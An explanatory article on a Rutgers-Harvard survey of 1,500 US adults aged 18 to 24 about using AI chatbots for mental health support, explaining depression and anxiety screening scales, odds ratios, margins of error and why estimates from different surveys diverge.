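# The November 2026 Survey of US Young Adults Who Use AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support

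## What a survey of chatbot use and symptoms measures

Researchers at Rutgers and Harvard surveyed 1,500 US adults aged 18 to 24 and published the results in the medical journal JAMA Network Open on 30 November 2026. Of the respondents, 34% said they had ever used an AI chatbot for mental health support, and 27% said they had done so in the past month. The past-month users were more likely than the rest to report significant symptoms of depression and anxiety and to talk to friends and family, but no more likely to seek professional help.

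Several of those terms are looser than they look, and a few are more technical.

### Which chatbots, and what counts as support

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take on any task a user types in, from fixing a spreadsheet to talking through a breakup. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI and Replika, play a friend or a character. Developers design and test therapy chatbots to deliver mental health care. Two early ones, Woebot and Wysa, mostly followed scripts and decision trees. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, generates replies with a language model (software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text). Its developers trained the model on techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking therapy. These categories overlap somewhat, since one of the characters on Character.AI is a psychologist.

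Researchers have mostly tested chatbots designed for therapy, but the public mostly uses general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 349 people in Belgium who had used a chatbot for mental health support. ChatGPT had been used by 96% of the students and 87% of the members of the general public. No respondent mentioned the therapy chatbots Woebot or Wysa, which may be partly because neither is available in Dutch.

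"Support" is harder to define. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (2025), a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, defined the behaviour as "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, or nervous", which covers both a single question about nerves before a driving test and a long conversation every night. Of the 112 respondents who had sought such advice, 10 did so daily or almost daily and 30 hardly ever. Another three chose "never", which is inconsistent with having sought advice at all.

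The Belgian figures vary just as widely. None of the 73 students talked to a chatbot about their mental health every day, more than two thirds did so rarely, and 40% said their conversations usually lasted under five minutes. In the public sample, 16% had these conversations every day, and 18% usually talked for more than half an hour. A yes-or-no question puts all of these people in one group, whether they wanted a sounding board, company, or information about their medication.

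### How a questionnaire measures depression and anxiety

Psychiatric interviews are too slow and expensive for most surveys, so researchers use short questionnaires called screening scales. The total score can indicate likely depression or anxiety, but it isn't a diagnosis. The PHQ-9, one of the most widely used scales, screens for depression, and the GAD-7 screens for anxiety.

A person filling in the PHQ-9 marks how often each of nine problems has bothered them over the last two weeks. The University of Washington's *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* gives the full wording. In short, the nine are:

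- little interest or pleasure in doing things
- low mood or hopelessness
- sleeping too little or too much
- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
- feeling like a failure
- trouble concentrating
- moving noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless
- thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead

Each of the nine answers scores 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" or 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) set cutoffs at 5, 10, 15 and 20 for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, partly because clinicians would find those numbers easy to remember. A score of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen.

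The GAD-7 has seven items with the same four answer choices, and total scores range from 0 to 21. The items in the Nebraska Hospital Association's *Generalized Anxiety Disorder Screener (GAD-7)* include worry that the person can't stop, trouble relaxing, irritability and fear that something awful might happen. Dartmouth-Hitchcock (2021), a US hospital system, sets cutoffs at 5, 10 and 15 and recommends further evaluation for scores of 10 or higher.

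A person can screen positive for depression without meeting the criteria for a diagnosis. During exam season, a student might sleep badly, feel tired, skip meals, have trouble concentrating and fidget on more than half the days. Those five items score 2 points each, and the total of 10 is a positive screen. But the diagnostic rule that Kroenke and colleagues give for major depression requires at least five symptoms at roughly that frequency, and one of them has to be low mood or loss of interest, neither of which the student has. A clinician would also have to rule out physical illness, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making the diagnosis, and a questionnaire can't do that.

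Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals, who did not know the scores, interview 580 patients by telephone within 48 hours of the questionnaire. The interviewers found major depression in 41 patients, 36 of whom had scored 10 or more. Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who score at or above the cutoff, was therefore 88%. Specificity, the share of people without the condition who score below it, was also 88%. Because 539 patients did not have major depression, the 12% of them who scored 10 or more came to 67 people. Of the 103 patients with scores that high, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder, and 33 had no depressive disorder.

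The general relation is simple enough to write out:

share screening positive = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

A pooled analysis of 42 studies found that a cut-off of 10 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. If 10% of a population has major depression, 8.5% of the population will be true positives and 13.5% false positives, so 22% will screen positive. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) warn in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* that reporting the share above the cut-off as the share with depression can overstate prevalence two- to threefold, most of all where depression is rare.

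Köse and colleagues then tried to correct for this in a large federal health survey of US adults. About 9.5% of the respondents had scored 10 or more. At a specificity of 85%, about 15% would have scored that high even if nobody had been depressed, so the scale must wrongly flag fewer people in the general population than the diagnostic studies suggest. Their central estimate for major depression was around 4%, with a plausible range of 0 to 15%. It is therefore hard to convert a positive-screen rate into a rate of illness, even with estimates of the error rates.

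Comparisons between groups are more reliable. If the scale misclassifies chatbot users and non-users at the same rates, its errors will shrink a real difference between them but won't create a false one. With the same 85% figures, true rates of 20% and 10% would show up as 29% and 22%. The error rates could differ, though, because people who discuss their feelings with a chatbot might become more likely to notice or report symptoms.

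### One questionnaire, several questionnaires, or an experiment

The Rutgers-Harvard survey is cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered it once. It can therefore show that chatbot use and symptoms are associated, but not which came first. People with low mood might turn to chatbots, long conversations with a chatbot might lower people's mood, or something else, such as a lonely first year at university, might cause both the low mood and the chatbot use.

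In a longitudinal study, researchers question the same people several times, so they can see which changes came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes one in which anxiety and depression among Chinese adolescents predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This order is useful evidence about cause, though a third factor could still cause both changes, one sooner than the other.

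A randomised trial deals with third factors by assigning the chatbot at random. The groups then start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is evidence of the chatbot's effect. But a trial tests one product, under supervision, on people who agreed to take part. The Therabot trial lasted four weeks, with four more of follow-up. Its results don't show what happens to someone who has been confiding in ChatGPT since school.

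### Who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited, for example because researchers draw addresses at random from a near-complete list. An opt-in sample is a nonprobability sample made up of people who volunteered for a survey panel. Opt-in samples are cheap and can be very large. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* used an opt-in internet survey with 20,847 participants across all 50 states.

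Researchers usually weight the answers afterwards so that the sample resembles the population. If men are half of the population but only 40% of the sample, each man's answers count 1.25 times and each woman's about 0.83 times. Published tables often show these weighted percentages beside unweighted head counts, so dividing one head count by another won't quite reproduce the percentage.

Weighting corrects only the imbalances that researchers can measure and have population figures for. Young adults who fill in online questionnaires for small rewards may well be more comfortable with chatbots than others of the same age, sex and education, and weighting on those three traits will not remove that difference. A bigger sample will not remove it either. In a simple random sample of 1,500 people, a result of 34% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way, but that margin covers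 only chance variation in who is sampled, not bias from who joined the panel.

The way a survey recruits people can make some questions impossible to answer. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited their public sample through social media, newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures, with a call addressed to people who already used chatbots for their mental health. We can learn something about how such users behave from their answers but, as Bernaerts and colleagues note, not how many such users there are.

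### Reading an odds ratio

Researchers tend to report the link between chatbot use and symptoms as an odds ratio, which is probably the number readers misunderstand most often. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another.

If 30% of non-users screen positive for depression, their odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the odds ratio for users is 1.5, their odds are 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a percentage: 0.64 / 1.64 = 39%. Misreading "1.5 times the odds" as "1.5 times as likely" would give 45%.

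Treating an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities causes little error when the outcome is rare. If 3% of non-users screened positive, an odds ratio of 1.5 would put users at 4.4%, and the mistaken reading would put them at 4.5%. The error is considerable in this survey because positive screens are not rare among young adults.

The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026), a news release about a study of nearly 100,000 young adults led by Yusen Zhai, gives a real example. Those who used generative AI for any health-related question, a broader group than people seeking mental health support, had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety. About 52% of them screened positive, compared with about 43% of the other young adults, which makes a positive screen about a fifth more likely. "52% greater odds" is correct, but most people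 will think it means a much larger difference.

The unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.44, a little below the published 1.52. Adjustment probably explains most of the difference. An adjusted odds ratio estimates what the ratio would be if the two groups had the same mix of certain characteristics, which in Zhai's study included age, race and ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status. Adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it can't account for anything the researchers didn't measure, and it can't show whether chatbot use leads to symptoms or symptoms lead to chatbot use.

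### How common symptoms are

The National Institute of Mental Health, the US government's mental health research agency, estimates that 8.4% of US adults of all ages have major depressive disorder, a figure that Köse and colleagues cite. In the University of Florida study, which used answers from 2023 and 2024, 38% of the young adults who did not ask AI about their health screened positive for depression, as did 47% of those who did ask. The participants' youth may explain some of the gap between 8.4% and 38%. Some of it must also come from the difference between having a disorder and scoring above a screening cutoff, so the 38% does not measure the share of young Americans with clinical depression.

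Many people with a disorder get no care for it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* cites a finding that 4 in 10 US teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year reported receiving no mental health services. The gap in care was larger for anxiety disorders. These teenagers are a younger group than the one in the Rutgers-Harvard survey.

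## The Rutgers-Harvard survey and what it found

### The authors

Jon-Patrick Allem, an associate professor of social and behavioural sciences at the Rutgers School of Public Health, led the survey. Alex Russell, an assistant professor of psychiatry at Harvard Medical School, was a coauthor. Their article is titled *Generative AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Support, Symptoms, and Help-Seeking in U.S. Young Adults*.

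Public accounts differ slightly on who the first author is. *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Neuroscience News, 2026), which follows the Rutgers press release, calls Allem the "lead author". But the Russian doctor Хусаинов (2026), in *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой*, cites the article as "Russell A. M. et al." and describes Allem as the head of the project. Medical journals usually list the researcher who did most of the work first and the senior researcher last. So Russell is probably the first author and Allem the senior one, whom a press office might reasonably call the lead.

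The "et al." also suggests at least one more author, because a citation of a two-person article would normally give both names. The public accounts don't name anyone else. They leave out who funded the survey and what interests the authors declared, which would be useful to know because the study is relevant to the business of both therapists and AI companies.

### What the researchers asked

The researchers asked 1,500 people aged 18 to 24 whether they had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI for mental health support. They also measured symptoms of depression and anxiety, and asked whether respondents had turned to friends, family or professionals. The reported results combine users of general-purpose and companion chatbots, so we can't tell whether people who confide in a Character.AI character differ from people who ask ChatGPT about panic attacks.

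The public accounts do not include the exact wording of the question on chatbot use, and their paraphrases differ. Хусаинов describes it as a question about advice or support with emotional difficulties. 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026), a Ukrainian news story that draws on the technology site Digital Trends, describes it as a question about help with psychological problems. Neuroscience News switches between "support", "guidance" and "advice". A student who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might well answer yes to a question about emotional difficulties but no to one about psychological problems.

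The accounts also leave out:

- the survey panel, and whether it was a probability sample or an opt-in sample
- the dates of the survey
- the response rate
- any weighting
- the screening scales and their cutoffs
- the characteristics that the researchers adjusted for

Neuroscience News calls the study a "national survey", but that term doesn't specify the type of sample, since an opt-in panel can also be national.

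Without the survey's dates, readers can't tell which month the "past month" was, and a month of final exams would probably look different from July. The dates also matter because chatbot use has been changing quickly, and journals often publish surveys many months after the last response.

The accounts describe the symptoms as "significant", "substantial" or "clinically notable". This presumably means a score above some cutoff, but who that includes depends on the cutoff. On the PHQ-9, a cutoff of 10 includes everyone with moderate symptoms, while a cutoff of 15 excludes them all. In the phrase "significantly more likely to report substantial symptoms", the word "significantly" is a statistical term meaning that the difference between the groups was larger than chance would usually produce. It doesn't describe how ill anyone was.

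### How many had used a chatbot for support

The lifetime figure was 34.1%, or about 512 of the 1,500 respondents. The past-month figure was 27%, or about 405. If the researchers weighted the answers, the actual head counts will differ slightly.

Of the 512 people who had ever used a chatbot for support, 405 (79%) had done so in the past month. About 107 people, or 7% of the sample, had used one at some point but not in the past month. These figures don't show that most people who try this keep doing it. If many people had started recently, the 79% would be high even if most of them were about to stop. Someone who first tried it two weeks before the survey and didn't like it counts as both a lifetime user and a past-month user.

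The margin of error of 2.4 points for a simple random sample comes from the standard error of the lifetime figure:

√(0.341 × 0.659 / 1,500) = 0.0122, or 1.22 percentage points

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, so the range is 31.7% to 36.5%. For past-month use, the same calculation gives about 25% to 29%.

Weighting would make these ranges wider, because some people's answers would count for more than others'. Statisticians call the increase in variance the design effect, and a common approximation for it is:

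design effect = average of the squared weights / square of the average weight

The 2.4-point margin of error is best treated as a minimum, because weighting can increase it. If a sample is 40% men and is weighted so that men count for half, the design effect is only 1.04 and the margin hardly changes. But researchers often weight on age, race, education and region together, which makes the weights much more uneven. A design effect of 1.5 would give the 1,500 respondents the precision of only 1,000 unweighted ones and raise the margin to 2.9 points. A design effect of 2 would raise it to 3.4 points.

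Some of the coverage presented the lifetime figure as current use. The web description of the Neuroscience News article says "34% use AI chatbots" for mental health support and links this use to higher symptoms. But the 34% includes anyone who has ever tried it, even once, while the finding on symptoms concerns the 27% who had used a chatbot in the past month. The opening of the 24 Канал story has the same problem, although the story later explains that the symptom result is about recent users. Wong (2026), in *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI*, more carefully describes the 34.1% as "ever using". In a headline about current use, "about one in four" would be closer.

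24 Канал also presents the 34.1% as a rise from 22.2% in 2024 and 24.1% in 2025. The 22.2% matches the figure for 18-to-21-year-olds in HealthDay's *13 percent of US teens young adults use generative AI* (2025), a story about a survey by researchers at the think tank RAND. If the number came from that survey, a different age range or question could explain some of the apparent rise.

### The reasons people gave

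Of the respondents who had used a chatbot for support, 58.4% said they did so because it was available at any time, 24 Канал reported. Almost half (49.6%) said they felt less judged by a chatbot than by people, and 35.9% cited its lower cost compared with professional therapy. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one reason.

Those figures represent roughly 299, 254 and 184 of the 512 or so people who had used a chatbot this way. Because the group is that small, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The results also depend on which reasons the questionnaire offered, and 24 Канал doesn't give the full list.

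Cost ranked lower among the reported reasons than one might expect, given how expensive therapy is in the United States. Allem attributes chatbot use more to convenience and embarrassment. "It can be uncomfortable for young adults to say they need help," Allem said, adding that chatbots are anonymous and available around the clock. According to Хусаинов, Allem also blames the difficulty of getting an appointment, but the reported reasons include no figure for this.

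### Depression and anxiety among past-month users

Past-month users had 2.29 times the odds of reporting clinically significant symptoms of depression and 1.88 times the odds for anxiety. These adjusted odds ratios come from 24 Канал, which gives no confidence intervals (the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well). Its story summarizes another news article, so the numbers are at least two steps away from the original, but its figures for lifetime and past-month use match those in other accounts.

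Converting the odds ratios into percentages requires knowing what share of non-users had significant symptoms, which the accounts also leave out. The table shows what the odds ratios would imply for several possible shares. The conversion is approximate because the ratios are adjusted.

| Non-users with significant symptoms | Past-month users, depression (odds ratio 2.29) | Past-month users, anxiety (odds ratio 1.88) |
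|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 32% |
| 30% | 50% | 45% |
| 40% | 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% |

In the University of Florida study, 38% of the comparison group screened positive for depression and about 43% for anxiety, which gives a rough idea of what the rates among non-users might be. If the non-users in this survey had the same rates, about 58% of past-month users would have significant depressive symptoms and about 59% would have significant anxiety. Users would then be about 1.5 times as likely as non-users to have significant depressive symptoms and 1.4 times as likely to have significant anxiety.

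On the same assumption, roughly 240 past-month users and 420 non-users would have significant depressive symptoms. Most of the young adults with symptoms would not have used a chatbot for support in the past month, because there are many more non-users. About four in ten past-month users would be below the cutoff.

These head counts also allow a rough estimate of the missing confidence intervals. The standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is:

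√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a and b are the numbers of users with and without symptoms, and c and d are the same for non-users. For depression, the standard error is about 0.12, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.9. For anxiety, the interval is roughly 1.5 to 2.4. Assuming that 20% of non-users have symptoms, instead of 38%, barely changes the result for depression. The real intervals are probably somewhat wider, because weighting and adjustment usually add uncertainty.

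Both ranges are well above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the link. But they also overlap a lot, so the difference between 2.29 and 1.88 doesn't show that chatbot use is more closely linked with depression than with anxiety.

It is also unclear who counted as a non-user. Allem compared past-month users with "someone who did not use a chatbot", which could mean everyone who hadn't used one in the past month or only people who never had. The broader group would include the 107 or so people who had stopped or who used chatbots only occasionally, and they would make up about a tenth of it. If their symptoms were closer to those of past-month users, including them would make the odds ratios a bit smaller.

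### Talking to friends, family and professionals

Past-month users were also more likely to turn to people they knew. 24 Канал reported that they sought support from friends 50% more often and were 63% more likely to turn to family members. Both figures probably come from odds ratios (1.50 and 1.63), like the results for symptoms. The researchers are unlikely to have analysed frequency for friends but probability for family, as the outlet's wording implies.

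The difference matters because these conversations are probably common. Suppose half of non-users had talked to friends. An odds ratio of 1.50 would then mean that 60% of past-month users had done so, whereas a 50% higher probability would mean 75%. For family, the corresponding figures would be 62% and about 82%. If more than two thirds of non-users had talked to friends, a 50% higher probability for past-month users would exceed 100%.

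Allem said past-month users were more likely to talk to friends and family "about certain mental health issues", a narrower description than in most of the coverage. The accounts don't specify which issues. Someone might talk readily about stress at work and never mention thoughts of suicide, so the finding isn't evidence that chatbot users are more open with people in general.

The researchers found no statistically significant link between chatbot use and seeking professional help. Neuroscience News and others reported that users were "no more likely" to seek such help, which is a slightly stronger claim. If a quarter of each group had seen a professional, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 2.5 percentage points, and a gap would need to be about 5 points to be significant. A result of 29% among past-month users and 25% among non-users would therefore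 count as "no significant link", although a real difference of that size would be worth knowing about. The confidence interval would show how large a difference the survey can rule out, but the accounts give no figures for this result.

The meaning of the result also depends on whether the researchers adjusted for symptoms. If they did, past-month chatbot users were about as likely to seek professional help as similarly distressed people who didn't use chatbots. If they didn't, users sought help at about the same rate as a group with fewer symptoms, which would be more worrying because people with more symptoms would normally be expected to get more care.

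### Limitations

The researchers emphasise that their results do not prove cause and effect, according to 24 Канал. Хусаинов thinks it more likely that symptoms lead people to chatbots than that chatbots cause symptoms, but a survey taken at one point in time can't confirm this.

Khusainov lists two other limitations, without attributing them to the paper. The answers depend on respondents' honesty and memory, and all respondents were in the United States. Memory is probably a bigger problem for lifetime use than for past-month use, since a brief exchange with ChatGPT two years ago is easy to forget. Honesty could also affect the link with symptoms. People who are more willing to admit personal things in a questionnaire would be more likely to report both chatbot use and low mood, even if the two were unrelated.

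## Why surveys disagree on how many people do this

Estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for mental health support range from under 3% to over 50% in other surveys, compared with 34.1% in the Rutgers-Harvard survey.

The closest comparisons are two surveys by the think tank RAND. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. It found that 13.1% had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The figure was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, but it comes from only 147 people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of 1,009 people in the same age range in November 2025. The figures were 19.2% overall and 24.1% among the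 322 respondents aged 18 to 21.

Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% of 1,805 US adults used AI for mental health support at least one day in a typical week. Only 5.5% met the stricter definition of heavy use, which meant using it every day, or on fewer days but for long stretches. The respondents were 18 to 49 years old, and only 658 were under 30. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. The study found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health.

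The lowest figure comes from English schools, where *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7% of 24,132 students had used AI for mental health support in the past year. But the Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports 25% for teenagers in England and Wales, also over a year.

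Two polls of US adults of all ages are nearly as far apart. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Less than three months earlier, a George Mason University survey had found 53.6%, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*.

| Source | People | Date | What counted | Result |
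|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues (RAND) | 1,058 in the US, aged 12–21 | Feb–Mar 2025 | Ever, when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% (22.2% at 18–21) |
| McBain and colleagues (RAND) | 1,009 in the US, aged 12–21 | Nov 2025 | Ever, when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% (24.1% at 18–21) |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, mean age 14 | Feb–May 2025 | Past year, on a list of kinds of support | 2.7% |
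| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 in England and Wales, aged 13–17 | 2025 | Past year | 25% |
| Ueda | 1,805 US adults, aged 18–49 | Oct 2025 | At least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| Open Minds (George Mason) | 507 US adults | Dec 2025 | To help manage stress, anxiety or other needs | 53.6% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults | Feb–Mar 2026 | Past year, information or advice | 16% (28% at 18–29) |
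| Gawel (Hadar Shoval) | Adults who use generative AI | Published 2026 | Emotional support, coping advice or other help | Nearly a third |

### Age and country

Use rises steeply through the teens. In RAND's follow-up, about 10% of those aged 12 to 14 had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice, compared with about 19% at 15 to 17 and 24% at 18 to 21. Use is lower among older adults. KFF found 28% at ages 18 to 29, 18% at 30 to 49 and 8% from 50 up. In Ueda, though, people in their thirties had higher odds of weekly use than people under 30. Most of the evidence still puts the Rutgers-Harvard survey's age group near the peak, so its figure should be well above one for all adults or for schoolchildren.

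Age can't explain the English result, though. More than half of the students in Okechukwu and colleagues' sample were in the school years for ages 11 to 14. Even if all 662 students who had used AI for support were in the older years, the rate among older students would be only about 6%, well below the Youth Endowment Fund's 25%.

Differences in survey method also make it hard to compare countries. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a review of surveys from 2024 to April 2026, lists rates of 37% for people aged 16 and over in the UK and 10% for Canadian adults, both from the second half of 2025. But even within one country, two surveys of English teenagers differ by a factor of nine, and two of American adults by a factor of three. Use may well differ between countries, for example because some have longer waiting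 lists, but such differences would be difficult to detect when methods vary this much.

### Growth over time

RAND's two surveys are the best evidence that use is growing, because the same team ran both and kept most of the questions. McBain and colleagues describe the rise from 13.1% to 19.2% as an increase of almost half in a year, but the surveys were about eight and a half months apart. They date the earlier survey to 2024, although its respondents answered in February and March 2025. The trend that 24 Канал reported starts with RAND's two figures for ages 18 to 21, followed by the Rutgers-Harvard figure for ages 18 to 24.

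Most of the increase between RAND's two surveys came from respondents under 18. Excluding 18-to-21-year-olds from each total, use rose from about 8% to 16%. Among 18-to-21-year-olds, it rose only 1.9 points, and because there were so few respondents that age, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10.

Even the increase among teenagers partly reflects changes in the survey. After weighting, 12-to-14-year-olds made up 20% of the follow-up sample, down from 30%, and restoring the earlier age mix would lower the follow-up's total from 19.2% to about 18%. The researchers also added the word "stressed" to the question, named Character.AI and Meta AI among the examples, and recruited from one survey panel instead of two.

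Most of the new users seem to have been occasional users. In early 2025, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly (8.6% of all respondents). By November, only 42.8% did (8.2% of all respondents). So the share of young people who had ever tried this rose by about half, while the share doing it regularly barely changed. Perhaps many people had tried it once or twice out of curiosity, or perhaps the word "stressed" led students to answer yes if they had asked ChatGPT about exam stress but wouldn't have described themselves as sad, angry or nervous.

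Polls about using chatbots for general health questions show steadier growth. KFF found that 17% of US adults used AI chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice. About two years later the figure was 29%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. Asking a chatbot about a rash differs from confiding in one, but both habits have probably grown for similar reasons.

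### Ever, in the past year or every week

For the same people and the same behaviour, weekly use can't exceed yearly use, and yearly use can't exceed lifetime use. But Ueda's 35% for weekly use is higher than the Rutgers-Harvard figure for lifetime use, and well above the roughly 22% that KFF's age breakdown implies for past-year use among adults aged 18 to 49. The time window must affect the results, but some other difference between the surveys has a larger effect here.

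The wording of Ueda's question may be part of the reason. Ueda asked respondents on how many days in a typical week they used generative AI or chatbots "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns". Someone who did this twice last month has to choose between "0 days", which seems wrong, and one day, which is too many. Two thirds of the weekly users reported one or two days. If many of them rounded up, the true weekly figure would be well below 35%.

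A lifetime figure includes people who have stopped using chatbots for mental health support, so in a fixed group it can only go up. General-purpose chatbots have been popular for only a few years, so the gap between lifetime and past-year use is probably still modest, but it will widen.

### Everyone, or only people who use AI

Hadar Shoval's "nearly a third" is a share of people who already use generative AI, while RAND's percentages are shares of all respondents, including those who have never used a chatbot. McBain and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot. If that rate held for RAND's whole sample, 19.2% of all respondents would equal 30% of chatbot users, which would remove most of the apparent disagreement with Hadar Shoval.

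Summaries of the research can easily mix percentages that measure different things. Bodner and colleagues estimate that about 27% of AI users turn to AI for mental health support, within a reported range of 3% to 70%. Their average includes KFF's 16% and RAND's 13.1%, which are shares of all respondents, so the 27% has no single clear denominator. The bottom of their range is a share of conversations rather than people. It comes from the AI company Anthropic, which classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude as "affective", a category that includes counselling, coaching and companionship. Someone who asks Claude for coding help 40 times and breakup advice once would count as a user in a survey, but only one of their 41 conversations would count as affective in Anthropic's analysis.

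A figure can lose its qualifications when it is repeated. Bodner and colleagues report that, in a survey of US adults with a mental disorder, 49% of those who used language models used them for mental health support. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, gives almost the same number for people with existing mental health challenges, but doesn't limit it to language model users. Shortening this to "49% of Americans" would also drop the condition that respondents had a mental disorder.

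### The wording of the question

In the RAND survey, McBain and colleagues asked about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous" so that 12-year-olds would understand the question. Nearly everyone has these feelings, including people who wouldn't say they had looked for "mental health support", the phrase used in accounts of the Rutgers-Harvard survey. RAND's wording should therefore produce the higher number, but it produced the lower one. Correcting for this difference might widen the gap between the surveys. However, "support" could include venting or talking to a chatbot for company late at night, whereas RAND asked only about advice or help. The simple way to measure the effect of the wording would be to give each version to a random half of one sample, but nobody has done this.

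Other surveys show the effect of wording more clearly. Bodner and colleagues list a 2025 survey of UK children aged 9 to 17 by the online safety organisation Internet Matters. It reported 3% for emotional help or therapy, but 23% for seeking advice. Someone citing the survey could use either figure, and the lower one is close to the 2.7% from English schools.

Ueda's respondents also gave different answers to two questions in the same short questionnaire. While 35% reported weekly use, only 19% picked generative AI and 6% picked mental health chatbots when choosing up to three places they usually turn for support or advice, so at most 25% picked either. With only three choices, people who use a chatbot a little may well leave it out in favor of family, friends or other options on the list.

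The English school survey similarly asked students what mental health support they had accessed, listing AI among options ranging from informational websites to specialist services. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that this framing made their estimate more conservative than those from surveys that begin with AI and ask what people use it for. A teenager thinking about counsellors and helplines may not count a chat with Snapchat's My AI.

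The George Mason question was broader, since people can manage stress with almost any activity. Asking a chatbot to plan a hectic week might count. KFF asked about information or advice on "mental health or emotional wellbeing", which also sounds broad but is harder to say yes to by accident. Wording probably explains much of the difference between 53.6% and 16%, although sampling could also have contributed.

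### Who agrees to answer

RAND and KFF recruited mainly from probability panels. Ueda used an opt-in panel with quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity, did not weight the answers, and warned against reading the results as national estimates. The invitation said the survey was about seeking help for mental health, and 70% of participants had seen a mental health professional at some point. People with that history were more likely to use AI for support, so if the survey attracted too many of them, its 35% figure is too high for the general population.

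Bodner and colleagues compared polls that verified respondents' identities with online polls that reported no such verification. The average was 19% for the verified polls and 35.8% for the others. The difference is suggestive because the Rutgers-Harvard figure is close to the higher average, but only five polls were verified, and they covered very different groups, from US university students to adults of all ages.

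One of the five figures appears to use the wrong denominator. Bodner and colleagues list an Australian study at 47% of community members, while *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* gives 28% for the same study. Most likely, 28% had used AI and 47% of those had used it as a therapist, which would be 13% of everyone. With that correction, the average for verified polls drops from 19% to 12%, and the gap with unverified polls widens.

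Bots are a newer worry. Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that 30 to 50% of responses in some online surveys may come from AI. A bot that answers yes too readily would inflate the count of users. Ueda looked for careless answers and found few. Five people finished in under a minute, and 11 gave the same response to every item on the attitude scales, but a competent bot would pass both checks.

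Random invitations don't guarantee a representative sample either. Half of the people RAND contacted in early 2025 didn't respond. The English survey covered only schools that chose to join, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and a quarter of the students who consented never reached the question about AI.

### RAND's 22.2% against 34.1%

RAND's early 2025 figure for ages 18 to 21 is 11.9 points below the Rutgers-Harvard figure. With 147 respondents, the standard error of the RAND estimate is:

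√(0.222 × 0.778 / 147) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The simple 95% interval is therefore 15.5% to 28.9%, which doesn't overlap with the Rutgers-Harvard survey's interval of 31.7% to 36.5%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two estimates is about 5 to 19 points.

These intervals are too narrow because they don't account for weighting. KFF reports a margin of error of 6 points for groups of 449 people, compared with 4.6 for a simple random sample of that size, so its design effect is about 1.7. If both surveys had a design effect that large, RAND's interval would be 13% to 31%, and the interval for the gap would be 3 to 21 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could easily have made the gap look twice or half as big as it is.

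RAND's survey stopped at age 21, but the absence of 22-to-24-year-olds doesn't plausibly explain its lower figure. If 18-to-21-year-olds in the Rutgers-Harvard survey had used chatbots at RAND's rate of 22.2%, half of the 22-to-24-year-olds would have needed to do so to bring the total up to 34.1%. A jump from 22% to 50% at age 22 isn't believable, particularly as KFF found 28% for everyone aged 18 to 29.

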